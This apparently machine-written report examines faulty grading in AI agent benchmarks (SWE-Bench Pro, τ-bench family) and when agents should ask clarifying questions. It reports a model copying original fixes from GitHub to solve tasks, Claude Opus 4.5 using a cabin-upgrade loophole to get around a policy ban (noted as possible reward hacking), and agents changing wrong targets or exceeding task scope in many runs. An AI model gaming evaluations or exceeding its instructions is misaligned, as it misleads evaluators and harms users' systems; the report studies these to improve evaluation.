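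OpenAI has also changed its terms and now calls narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts", which moves the blame for the second fault from the test to the task. The fault in the SymPy task can be described either way, because a benchmark's authors could remove the tests for the two other issues or tell the agent about those issues. Both repairs would make the grading fair, but they would give the agent different jobs.

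### Repairing the instructions

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the instructions. If the original fix added a behaviour and a hidden test checks it, the instruction has to state that behaviour, but not how the fix achieves it. The team never edited a test to match an instruction, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. They discarded a task if a test checked how the developer happened to write the fix, because stating that detail would have given the solution away.

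They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks, discarded 89 and released the remaining 642 in October 2026. Of the 480 affected tasks, 141 had tests that required something the task did not state. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or its environment. In some runs, for example, the old grader could not install its test files because the agent had edited one of them, as a correct solution required.

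In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the scanner should use the name of the application's folder instead. Agents did this and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expects "Sample". Every agent the team tried failed. Once the instruction said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they ran solved the task.

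The team checked each repaired instruction by giving it to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix. The repair went into the benchmark only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This check shows only that one competent person could succeed from the text alone, not that every correct solution would pass, but it catches omissions that the instruction's author is likely to overlook.

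On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solves 87.2%. The team also blocked the agents' internet access during the tasks. In an earlier run, one model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when the team blocked the site.

Writing everything down can make instructions unnaturally long. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a Pro instruction of about 6,000 characters that names some 39 pieces of code, far more than a manager would normally tell an experienced engineer. Senior SWE-Bench's own tasks have short, natural instructions. An AI agent follows recipes from experts to write tests that adapt to each submitted solution, so a function can have any name. This avoids the import error in pylint-4551, but two solutions to the same task may face tests of different strictness,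 and somebody has to check the agent that writes the tests.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Reviewing SWE-Bench Pro for the V2 release took 23 engineers 404 hours. Aggarwal and Hu wanted to find overspecified tests without new human labelling, using two language models as judges. The judges had to decide whether the tests would pass every correct fix by a competent developer who works in the repository and has read the task but has seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Contrived fixes don't count, nor do fixes that handle only the exact example in the issue.

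The judges answer with a score called the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. The examples come from the judges' instructions:

| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the task states | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | What a careful reader would also infer | 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3, and the test also checks −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test demands one exact message |
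| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls an internal function and expects "?" |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored each task from its description and test changes alone. The pair flagged a task if both gave it a 3 or a 4. Aggarwal and Hu tested the pair on 112 tasks that earlier human reviews had identified as overspecified and 94 that annotators and agents had both treated as fine. The pair flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the fine ones. Claude Opus 5.5 alone had the same rates, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 94% of the overspecified tasks and 18% of the fine ones. Adding a second judge therefore mainly helps a team that doesn't know in advance which judge is more careful.

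Across the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). The error rates allow a rough correction. If $x$ of the Verified tasks are really overspecified, the expected number of flags is:

$$0.893x + 0.043(500 - x) = 117$$

This gives an $x$ of about 112. Around 100 of the flags would be right and 17 wrong, and the judges would have missed about 12 tasks. The total number of flags is therefore about right, but roughly one in seven is false. The correction probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because the tasks used to measure it were clear cases. For Pro, nobody had a set of tasks known to be fine, so the false-flag rate there is unknown.

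The top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but among tasks of similar difficulty the gap was still more than 50 percentage points. This is consistent with the tests rejecting good work, but the failed patches could also be wrong.

### Relaxing the tests and grading again

To find out, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed patches from those agents on 108 of the flagged tasks. Each patch had failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking anything else. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests, removing only requirements the task didn't specify. Aggarwal and Hu gave it the judges' explanations and the original fix but none of the agents' patches, and it could decline if it judged the tests fair.

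A relaxed test still had to fail the unfixed code, and it had to pass both the original fix and the agents' patches that had passed before. The model produced acceptable tests for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed, counting every patch on the declined tasks as a fail.

Any weaker test will let more patches through, whether or not the original was unfair. As a control, the researchers repeated the exercise on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They also gave the model the same instructions for both groups, with no explanations from the judges:

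| Tasks | What the model had to do | Failed patches that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen what the judges found, or decline | 61% |
| Flagged | Look for unfair requirements without help, or decline | 49% |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% |
| Not flagged | Look for unfair requirements without help, or decline | 0% |

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that left all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged had also served as one of the judges and was partly repeating its earlier verdict. The 29% is more informative. Most of it came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Those patches deserved to fail, and some of the 61% probably did too.

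Relaxing a hidden test can correct one mistake and introduce another, as in the task pylint-4661. The issue is a request for Pylint to follow a standard that puts its data in ~/.local/share. The hidden test passes only if Pylint uses the folder for temporary cached files instead, and none of the top 30 agents passed it. All 30 of their patches pass the relaxed test, but that test accepts almost any path containing "pylint". It would even accept /tmp/pylint, which the issue does not support.

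If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks (up to 12 percentage points), and 28 of them would change rank. Forcing the model to loosen the unflagged tests would add only 2 to 6 tasks per agent. Aggarwal and Hu treat the larger gains as upper limits on the credit agents lose to unfair tests, which seems right given the control.

### Tests that are too weak

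In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite fault, in which wrong patches pass. They had a model write tests for relevant code that the original tests never reached. The model also wrote plausible but wrong versions of each original fix, and whenever one passed the existing tests, it wrote a new test to catch it. The team then regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 Verified agents. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of them, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

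One Django task requires the agent to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail on a numeric one. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But if an issue gives no sign that passwords can be numbers, a test that uses a numeric password may demand more than the task says.

They ran into this problem elsewhere in their own work. They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the original fix and needed correcting. Even without those 53 tasks, about 15% of patches (1,683) fail the stronger tests, so weak tests remain a large problem.

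Verified scores are thus too low where the tests are too strict and too high where they are too weak, and the two errors do not cancel. TRAE, a coding agent that runs on ByteDance's Doubao model, moves from third place to first when Aggarwal and Hu relax the tests, but drops from first to fifth when Yu and colleagues strengthen them. The two studies used slightly different versions of the leaderboard, but an agent's rank clearly depends on which fault the evaluator fixes. Even if the tests were perfect, a project's maintainers might still refuse to merge a patch that passes them.

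### A procedure for checking a test

A team can combine these methods to check its own tests. One example is django-16667, which concerns a form element with separate fields for year, month and day. According to the issue, a request with an enormous number in one of these fields causes a crash. The hidden test submits such a number and passes only if the element returns exactly "0-0-0".

1. List everything the tests require, including each name they import, each input they use and each value, order or message they compare. Here, the element has to survive the number and has to return "0-0-0".
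2. Mark each requirement as stated, conventional or open. Quote the sentence or point to the code that settles it. The issue states that the element should survive the number, but it leaves the returned value open.
3. For each open requirement, write a correct solution that breaks it. In this case, a developer could return the submitted values unchanged, as the element already does with other invalid dates. If nobody can write such a solution, the requirement probably wasn't open.
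4. Relax the test, or add the missing requirement to the task. A relaxed test could submit the whole form and check that Django rejects the date, whatever text the element returns.
5. Run the relaxed test on the original fix and the alternative solution, which should both pass. Then run it on the unfixed code and on several wrong solutions, which should all fail.

The wrong solutions in the last step guard against loosening the tests too much. If the relaxed test checked only for a crash, it would accept a patch that silently replaced the impossible date with today's. Aggarwal and Hu ran their relaxed tests on the unfixed code but not on a set of wrong patches, which is how /tmp/pylint could pass. The method Yu and colleagues used to generate plausible wrong fixes would supply those patches.

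A reviewer needs access to the repository to mark a requirement as conventional. Aggarwal and Hu's judges did not have that access, and the researchers acknowledge that this can cause both false flags and misses. In step 4, the choice between adding a detail to the task and loosening the test depends on whether anyone needs the detail. If another program reads a file called results.csv, the task should give that name. If the original fix just happened to use that name, the test should accept any name. If neither repair is possible without giving away the solution, the task has to be removed.

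Few teams can do all this for every test, but models can pick the tasks that people should examine. Aggarwal and Hu spent only $94 in model fees to judge every task in both benchmarks, including those used for validation. Failed attempts by strong agents can also reveal faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues used them to find 39 suspect tasks that an audit of the instructions and tests had missed, because some faults go unnoticed until an agent writes a sound solution and fails anyway.

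Some requirements will remain disputed, and Wu and colleagues recommend recording those judgments as uncertain instead of forcing a decision. These records are most useful when others can read them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should include an audit trail listing the hidden requirements its tests rely on. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings on Pro without a label for each task. Without those labels, another team cannot remove the same broken tasks and recalculate its own agent's score.

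## Checking whether the deployer's policy settles the case

An answer key for a customer-service task can have the same fault as an overspecified code test. If a company's policy can reasonably be read in two ways and the key accepts only one, an agent that follows the other will fail without making an error. The best evidence comes from τ-bench and its successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench, which the company Sierra develops and several teams have audited.

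### How the τ-bench family grades an agent

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent is given a written policy and tools that read or change a database. In an airline task, the agent might look up a reservation, check the cancellation rules, and then either cancel the trip or refuse. A program then compares the final database with one expected state, which an annotator sets by listing the actions a correct agent would take. For many airline tasks, the annotator lists no changes because the agent should refuse the request.

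τ²-bench added technical support for phone customers, who can act on their own side. According to Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, the agent may switch features on or off in the company's systems while the customer restarts the phone. Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026) has 375 tasks covering airlines, retail, telecoms and banking, and its maintainers rewrote many of the older airline tasks.

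The program returns the same verdict every time, and an agent cannot improve its score by sounding polite or confident. But the grading is not fully objective, because it depends on the annotator's judgment of what the policy requires. The program cannot detect whether a colleague would have read the policy differently.

### Seven airline tasks with more than one defensible answer

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for such cases in the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench. The auditor starts with the policy alone and checks whether each clause covers the situation, handles edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and avoids unstated assumptions. A clause that fails any of these tests may be a "loophole", a point where a competent agent could use the text to justify more than one action. The refund rule in the Lisbon example would fail the edge-case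 test.

The auditor then reads failed runs. A loophole affects a task if the agent relied on a particular clause, the clause really is ambiguous or silent, and a competent human could defensibly have done the same. Cao found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy, and five of those affected seven tasks. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 had each attempted every task four times:

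| Task | What the policy leaves open | What the τ²-bench key requires | Passes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whether a customer with a delayed flight must change or cancel the booking to get a travel certificate | Issue $50 | 1 |
| 27 | The same | Issue $150 | 0 |
| 5 | Whether to offer compensation to an eligible customer who has not clearly asked for a change | Offer nothing | 9 |
| 13 | Whether an agent may cancel and rebook a trip that it may not modify | Refuse and transfer to a person | 9 |
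| 29 | The same | Change the flights | 5 |
| 32 | Whether a cabin upgrade lifts the ban on changing basic economy flights | Upgrade, then change the flights | 1 |
| 45 | The same | Refuse | 6 |

The models passed 37% of their attempts at these seven tasks and 51% at the others. GPT-5's pass rate dropped the most, from 64.5% on the other tasks to 32.1% on these, while the other two models' rates dropped by about five points each. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's rate should have dropped the least. That is plausible, but seven tasks is a small sample, and GPT-5's result depends heavily on one clause. If the annotator had read the compensation rule in Tasks 2 and 27 as GPT-5 did, up to seven more of its 28 attempts would have passed, raising its pass rate to as much as 57%.

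That rule covers customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel. The agent can offer them a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". On the strict reading, a customer who keeps the booking gets no certificate. On the lenient reading, "after" describes only the usual order of events, so that customer can still get one. The keys follow the lenient reading. In one attempt at Task 27, GPT-5 changed the flights to meet the condition and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. The attempt failed because the expected database contained no flight change.

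Some failures on these tasks are still agent errors. In one attempt at Task 2, Mistral applied the lenient reading of the rule, which is also the one used in the key, but issued $200 because it used the rate for cancelled flights and counted the passengers on the wrong reservation. That amount is wrong under both readings, so it is an objective error.

Cao distinguishes loopholes from annotation conflicts, in which no reading of the policy supports the answer key. A loophole calls for a clearer policy or several accepted answers, while a conflict calls for a new key. The two can be hard to tell apart. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which describes a subset of the original benchmark without its faulty tasks, lists certificates issued "without required preconditions" among the keys that contradict the policy. On that view, the policy does not support the lenient reading, and issuing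 the certificate is an error. The strict reading seems much stronger, since the rule begins with a customer who wants to change or cancel. Either way, an agent that withheld the certificate made no error.

Task 29 also looks more like a conflict. The customer wants to fly from Detroit to JFK instead of LaGuardia, and in the key, the agent modifies the booking directly. But the policy allows modifications only "without changing the origin, destination, and trip type". Unless "destination" means the city and not the airport, this change breaks the policy.

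### Upgrading a ticket to get around a ban

Tasks 32 and 45 depend on two rules in the airline policy: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". A customer with a basic economy ticket who wants different flights could therefore pay to upgrade to economy and then ask for the change.

Upgrading the ticket and then changing its flights is allowed if the ban on flight changes depends on the cabin the customer holds now. The upgrade changes the cabin but not the flights, as the policy requires. The ticket is then an ordinary economy ticket, so the agent can change its flights under the ordinary rules.

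Changing the flights after an upgrade is not allowed if the ban applies to the ticket as originally sold. The customer bought a cheap fare that excludes changes, and moving to a better seat does not alter those terms. The words "without changing the flights" give this reading some support, because they suggest that the deployer wanted to treat cabin changes and flight changes separately. The policy does not settle whether the original class still applies after an upgrade.

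The τ²-bench keys contain both answers. In Task 32, the customer wants a nonstop flight on the same day and is willing to upgrade, and the key has the agent make both changes. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency wants a refund and then a new date, and the key has the agent refuse. Kimi failed Task 32 after telling the customer that the ban would still apply after an upgrade, and it failed one attempt at Task 45 after trying the upgrade route. An agent that applied either reading consistently would probably pass one task and fail the other.

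Claude Opus 4.5 found this same upgrade loophole while helping a distressed airline customer. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, November 2025) quotes the model's reasoning. The model recognised that it could not change a basic economy flight, noticed the sentence about cabins, and planned to upgrade the ticket and then move the flights by two days, noting that this would cost the customer more. The benchmark's answer key required a refusal.

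Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but adds that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Under the rule for separating errors from preferences, the upgrade is preference-dependent. The airline might welcome the extra fare, or it might want passengers who need flexibility to pay for it when they book. Only the airline has the authority to decide, and neither the benchmark's failing grade nor Anthropic's approval shows what a real airline would want.

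### Keys that are simply wrong

Some disputes can be settled without consulting the deployer, because the answer key is wrong on any reading of the request. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from τ²-bench. A customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader looked for "1628" in the reply, a total that includes trips the customer was cancelling, so it failed the run even though the database and all five expected actions matched the key.

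Vaghasiya and colleagues list this example as retail Task 7, although it concerns flights. It appears to be airline Task 7. Cao found a different fault in that task's answer key, which has the agent cancel reservations that meet none of the policy's four conditions for cancellation. If so, the experts who passed the run were right that the agent gave the correct total, but a reviewer who checked each action against the policy would have found cancellations that it forbids.

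Across 112 τ²-bench tasks, the experts disagreed with 11 official verdicts. Eight runs had been wrongly failed and three wrongly passed. In one of those three, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without returning either. The run passed because the answer key didn't require any change to the database, and the agent hadn't made one.

### Finding the fault in a failed run

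*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-step procedure for deciding whether a failure is the agent's fault or the benchmark's. The reviewer, a person or a model, needs the transcript, the policy and the key.

1. Confirm that the benchmark marked the run as failed.
2. Compare the agent's actions with the written policy. If the agent clearly broke a rule, the failure is its own and the review ends. If the policy is ambiguous, treat minor deviations as compliant.
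3. Compare the result with the customer's request. If the agent ignored a core requirement and ambiguity cannot explain why, the failure is again its own.
4. Look for a fault in the benchmark. The key may conflict with the policy or with what the tools returned, or it may accept only one of several reasonable readings of the request.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent complied in steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

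Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply these steps to the original τ-bench airline tasks, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine keys contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was inevitable because they had used very low success rates to find suspicious tasks.

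The models flagged too many tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but the manual check confirmed only 23 and 24 of these. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other on some tasks. A separate review at Amazon flagged 24 tasks and reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 (a kappa of about 0.64). Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now carries a warning about known faults in 24 tasks.

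The procedure has two gaps. Step 4 covers ambiguous customer requests but not ambiguous policy clauses, so a reviewer might record the cabin upgrade as a conflict or miss it. The review also covers only failed runs, so reviewers would not find the agent that passed without returning the two orders. A team can fix both gaps by adding ambiguous policy clauses to step 4 and reviewing a sample of passing runs.

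### Grading without an answer key

A company that runs a real service has no answer key, so it often asks a model to judge each transcript. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether such a judge can replace an answer key. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, produced 2,160 runs on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Im graded every run with the benchmark's own scoring, with a GPT-4.1-mini judge, and with the same judge after adding the deployer's policy to its instructions.

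The remaining grader was a simple rule applied at the point of commitment, when the agent changes the database. The only fact it uses from the key is whether the task requires a change. A run passes if the agent made a change when the task required one and made none otherwise. The rule doesn't check whether the change was correct.

When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark had failed. To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the key or any grader's verdict, and then resolved their disagreements. They found 53 runs in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and 55 that were correct in every respect. Im also tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these runs:

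| Grader | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | 40 | 9 |
| The rule at the point of commitment | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 51 | 40 |

Adding the policy barely affected the weaker judge but made the stronger one so strict that it marked most of the correct runs as failures. The counts are not error rates for ordinary use, because Im chose the 120 runs partly for how graders disagreed about them.

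Im emphasises 11 runs in which the agent made a change when it should have made none. The GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11 in the main experiment, with or without the policy. The simple rule was certain to catch all 11, because Im included a run in this group only if the human labels called the decision wrong and the key required no change. The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test of the rule, and it missed more than half of them. In most of the cases it missed, a change was due, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

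The rule and the benchmark's scoring also both rely on the annotator's reading of the policy. An agent that upgrades the ticket in Task 45 fails both checks, so their agreement is not independent evidence of an error. A judge that reads the policy for itself could in principle notice the ambiguity, but Im allowed the judges to return only pass or fail.

People also found the policy hard to apply. In the first round, Im and the colleague agreed on whether a run complied with the policy only 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. They then relabelled the runs, judging only the final state. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both now called more runs compliant. No automatic grader matched the human labels on this question better than a rule that calls every run compliant. Im suggests turning each policy clause into a check on a specific event and keeping clauses that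 are open to interpretation separate.

### Clarifying the policy or rewriting the tasks

Sierra's maintainers repaired the airline benchmark task by task. By Cao's count, τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with loopholes, and left the policy's wording unchanged. A random choice of 29 tasks would include all seven only about 1.6% of the time, which suggests that the maintainers had noticed many of the same problems.

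The customer in Task 32 now asks for an upgrade and then a separate flight change, while the customer in Task 45 now refuses any upgrade. These revisions are compatible if the policy permits the upgrade and a customer can decline it, although Cao describes them as opposite answers to the same clause. The new Task 45 is fair, because the agent should refuse the flight change under either reading. Task 32 still has its original problem, because an agent that thinks the ban on flight changes still applies after an upgrade will refuse and fail, even though nothing in the policy shows that it is wrong.

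Cao would instead add a sentence to the policy saying that agents should not propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. One sentence can cover every future task and give all annotators the same rule. Task-by-task repairs leave the next annotator to guess what the maintainers intended.

However, the new sentence works for Task 32 only because τ³-bench had already rewritten the customer's script. In τ²-bench, the customer was willing to upgrade but didn't ask to, so under Cao's rule the agent should not have suggested upgrading and the key would have been wrong. The proposed rule on cancelling and rebooking has a similar problem. It requires an explicit request, yet Cao would let the agent offer to cancel and rebook in Task 29 because the customer's request implies it. The team therefore has to audit a new clause as it would the old one, and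 check every key the clause affects.

For a benchmark, clarifying the policy is the better first step when its authors know what they want the rule to be. They can then rewrite any task that remains unclear. A deployer can't rewrite tasks, because real customers don't follow scripts.

A deployer can also build the rule into the tools. The retail policy in τ²-bench has two ambiguous clauses, but neither affected a task, because the tools reject the disputed actions however the agent reads the clauses. An airline could similarly block flight changes on any ticket it originally sold as basic economy. Cao suggests that building rules into tools is harder for complicated policies, although comparing two domains cannot separate the effects of a complicated policy and permissive tools.

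Some teams may want to keep the ambiguity in their tests, since real policies contain so much of it. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear parts of Amazon's returns policy, such as what makes an item "unused". Each request has several defensible outcomes, which can include a full refund, a replacement or a refusal. Model judges assess how well the agent grounds its decision in the policy, not whether it reached one expected outcome. The models acting as agents agreed with their own earlier decisions more often than with each other's, which suggests that each tends to interpret the policy in its own way. A deployer could use such a test to choose a model whose interpretations suit the company, but the results do not belong in a count of errors.

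### Whether a competent employee would have known

One could object that a good employee doesn't need every rule spelled out. An experienced airline clerk would know why basic economy tickets are cheap and whether the company tolerates upgrades that get around the ban. If any competent person would know this, only one reading of the policy is admissible, and an agent that chose the other made an error.

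The objection is right that a rule's purpose can exclude a reading that its wording allows. But much of what the clerk knows comes from working at the airline. Cao notes that human employees can draw on institutional context and ask a supervisor, while agents often cannot. Borkakoty and colleagues add that organisations have developed escalation procedures, audits and precedents for such cases. An agent that has only the policy is more like a new clerk who hasn't yet been told how the airline handles upgrades. The company can give the agent this context by recording past decisions where the agent can find them.

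The history of these benchmarks also suggests that competent people would not always know. The annotator who wrote the τ²-bench keys for Tasks 2 and 27 awarded the certificates, and the τ³-bench maintainers, working from the same policy, removed them. A deployer can test the objection by giving the policy and a disputed case to several competent people who have never worked for the company. If they independently reach the same answer for the same reason, the policy probably settles the case. If only the company's staff agree, they are probably relying on something the agent was never told.

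## When an agent should have asked instead of guessing

Many agents can ask the user what an ambiguous instruction means. When an agent picks one of several plausible readings instead, the evaluator has to decide both whether that reading was acceptable and whether the agent was entitled to choose it without asking.

Suppose a user writes "delete the old backup", and two backups on the server fit that description. Deleting either one is a reasonable reading of the request, so the result depends on preference and is not an objective error. But if nobody can restore a deleted backup, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. It acted wrongly by deleting one without asking, even if it happened to pick the right one.

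### The ask-or-act rule

An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the cost of that wrong guess, exceeds the cost of the question:

$$p \times L > q$$

An agent should ask when $pL > q$, where $p$ is the chance that its best guess is wrong, $L$ is the time needed to fix the mistake, and $q$ is the time the question takes the user. Suppose $p$ is 30% and $q$ is 3 minutes. If the agent is choosing the colour of a button, and changing it takes 2 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes, so the agent should act. If the agent is about to delete data that would take 2,000 minutes to rebuild, the expected loss is 600 minutes, so it should ask.

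If an agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, a 3-minute question is worth asking when the mistake would waste more than 10 minutes. A question about the deletion is worth asking unless the agent is at least 99.85% sure that deleting is right.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the general version into a procedure for agents. The agent lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and works out the value of the best action it could take now, $V(b)$, where $b$ stands for those probabilities. For each question it could ask, it then imagines every answer $y$ and works out the value of the best action after hearing it:

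$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden of asking it. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the probabilities come from the language model itself, so an overconfident agent would still ask too few questions.

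The general version corrects two assumptions in the simple rule, one of which is that the user can always settle the doubt. If a mistake would waste 12 minutes, the expected loss is 3.6 minutes, and under the simple rule the agent should ask. But if the user knows the answer only half the time, asking saves 1.8 minutes on average, and the agent should act without asking.

The simple rule also assumes that the only alternative to asking is to go ahead. An agent could instead move the backup to an archive from which anyone can restore it in 5 minutes. The expected loss is then 1.5 minutes, so the agent doesn't need to ask. An agent that deletes the backup outright has passed up an easy, safe option, which is a fault even when nobody is available to answer.

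Some missing facts are not worth a question even though they matter to the user. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give an example in which an agent plans a candy blend from out-of-date ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent gains nothing by asking. The true price of maltose changes the blend. They measure this difference as regret:

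$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{without } h),\ \ell(x;\text{with } h)\}$$

The loss $\ell$ is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. The regret of a fact $h$ is the loss that even the safest plan $x$ could incur if the agent doesn't know whether $h$ holds. The regret is 0 for the syrup price and 0.093 for the maltose price.

An evaluator who applies the rule after a run has to estimate $p$ using only what the agent could see at the time. One way is to give the same materials to ten competent people and count how many choose differently from the agent. The user or the deployer should supply the costs, since the costs would fall on them.

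### How agents behave when information is missing

The gaps in SWE-bench tasks are accidental, but researchers who study clarification create them deliberately, usually by removing details from a complete task. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to condense the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It compared agents given the full issue, agents given only the condensed issue, and agents given the condensed issue and a simulated user they could question. When instructed that they had to ask questions about the condensed issues, Claude Sonnet 4 agents reached 89% of their success rate on the full issues.

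Without instructions about asking questions, the models almost never asked any. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the condensed issues and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full issues. When the prompt called questions critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. With that same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full issues, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. A low rate of asking may therefore be due to the prompt as much as the model.

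Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested newer models on 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, a platform for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed every test on 67% of the tasks, and the weakest model managed 39%. The researchers also tested two models with no client and with the full requirements:

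| Model | No client | Could question the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. In a separate run, the agents answered 512 questions about what the clients wanted. Depending on the model, they gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the request had left out but the client had fully explained. If an agent asks, gets a clear answer and then builds something else, the result is an objective error because the answer ruled out the other readings.

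SWE-Clar's instructions tell agents to ask, so its scores measure how well they ask, not whether they know when to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent in tasks where a wrong guess does damage. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting stale code branches or restarting a service. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The system and the correct action stay the same within each family.

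After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. It records separately whether the agent took the intended action, changed the wrong target, or did more than the task required. An agent that should delete one expired file but empties the whole folder has done more than the task required, even though it deleted the right file.

Ji and colleagues tested five agents, each a model paired with the software that runs it. The agents hit a wrong target or exceeded the scope in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets did the most harm. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were safe successes. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were.

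Potential damage had almost no effect on how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared or production system. Under the ask-or-act rule, a large rise in $L$ should have led to far more questions. But only the wording of the instruction indicated the danger, and two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small. Stronger agents may respond more to the danger.

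The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, an alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. Before blaming the model for not asking, an evaluator should check whether it had such a tool.

### When the original task stays the reference

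Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote one full and six reduced versions of each of 48 tasks. A reduced version makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four software set-ups, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored completion (whether the agent did the work) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the task's restrictions), and a success required both:

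| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
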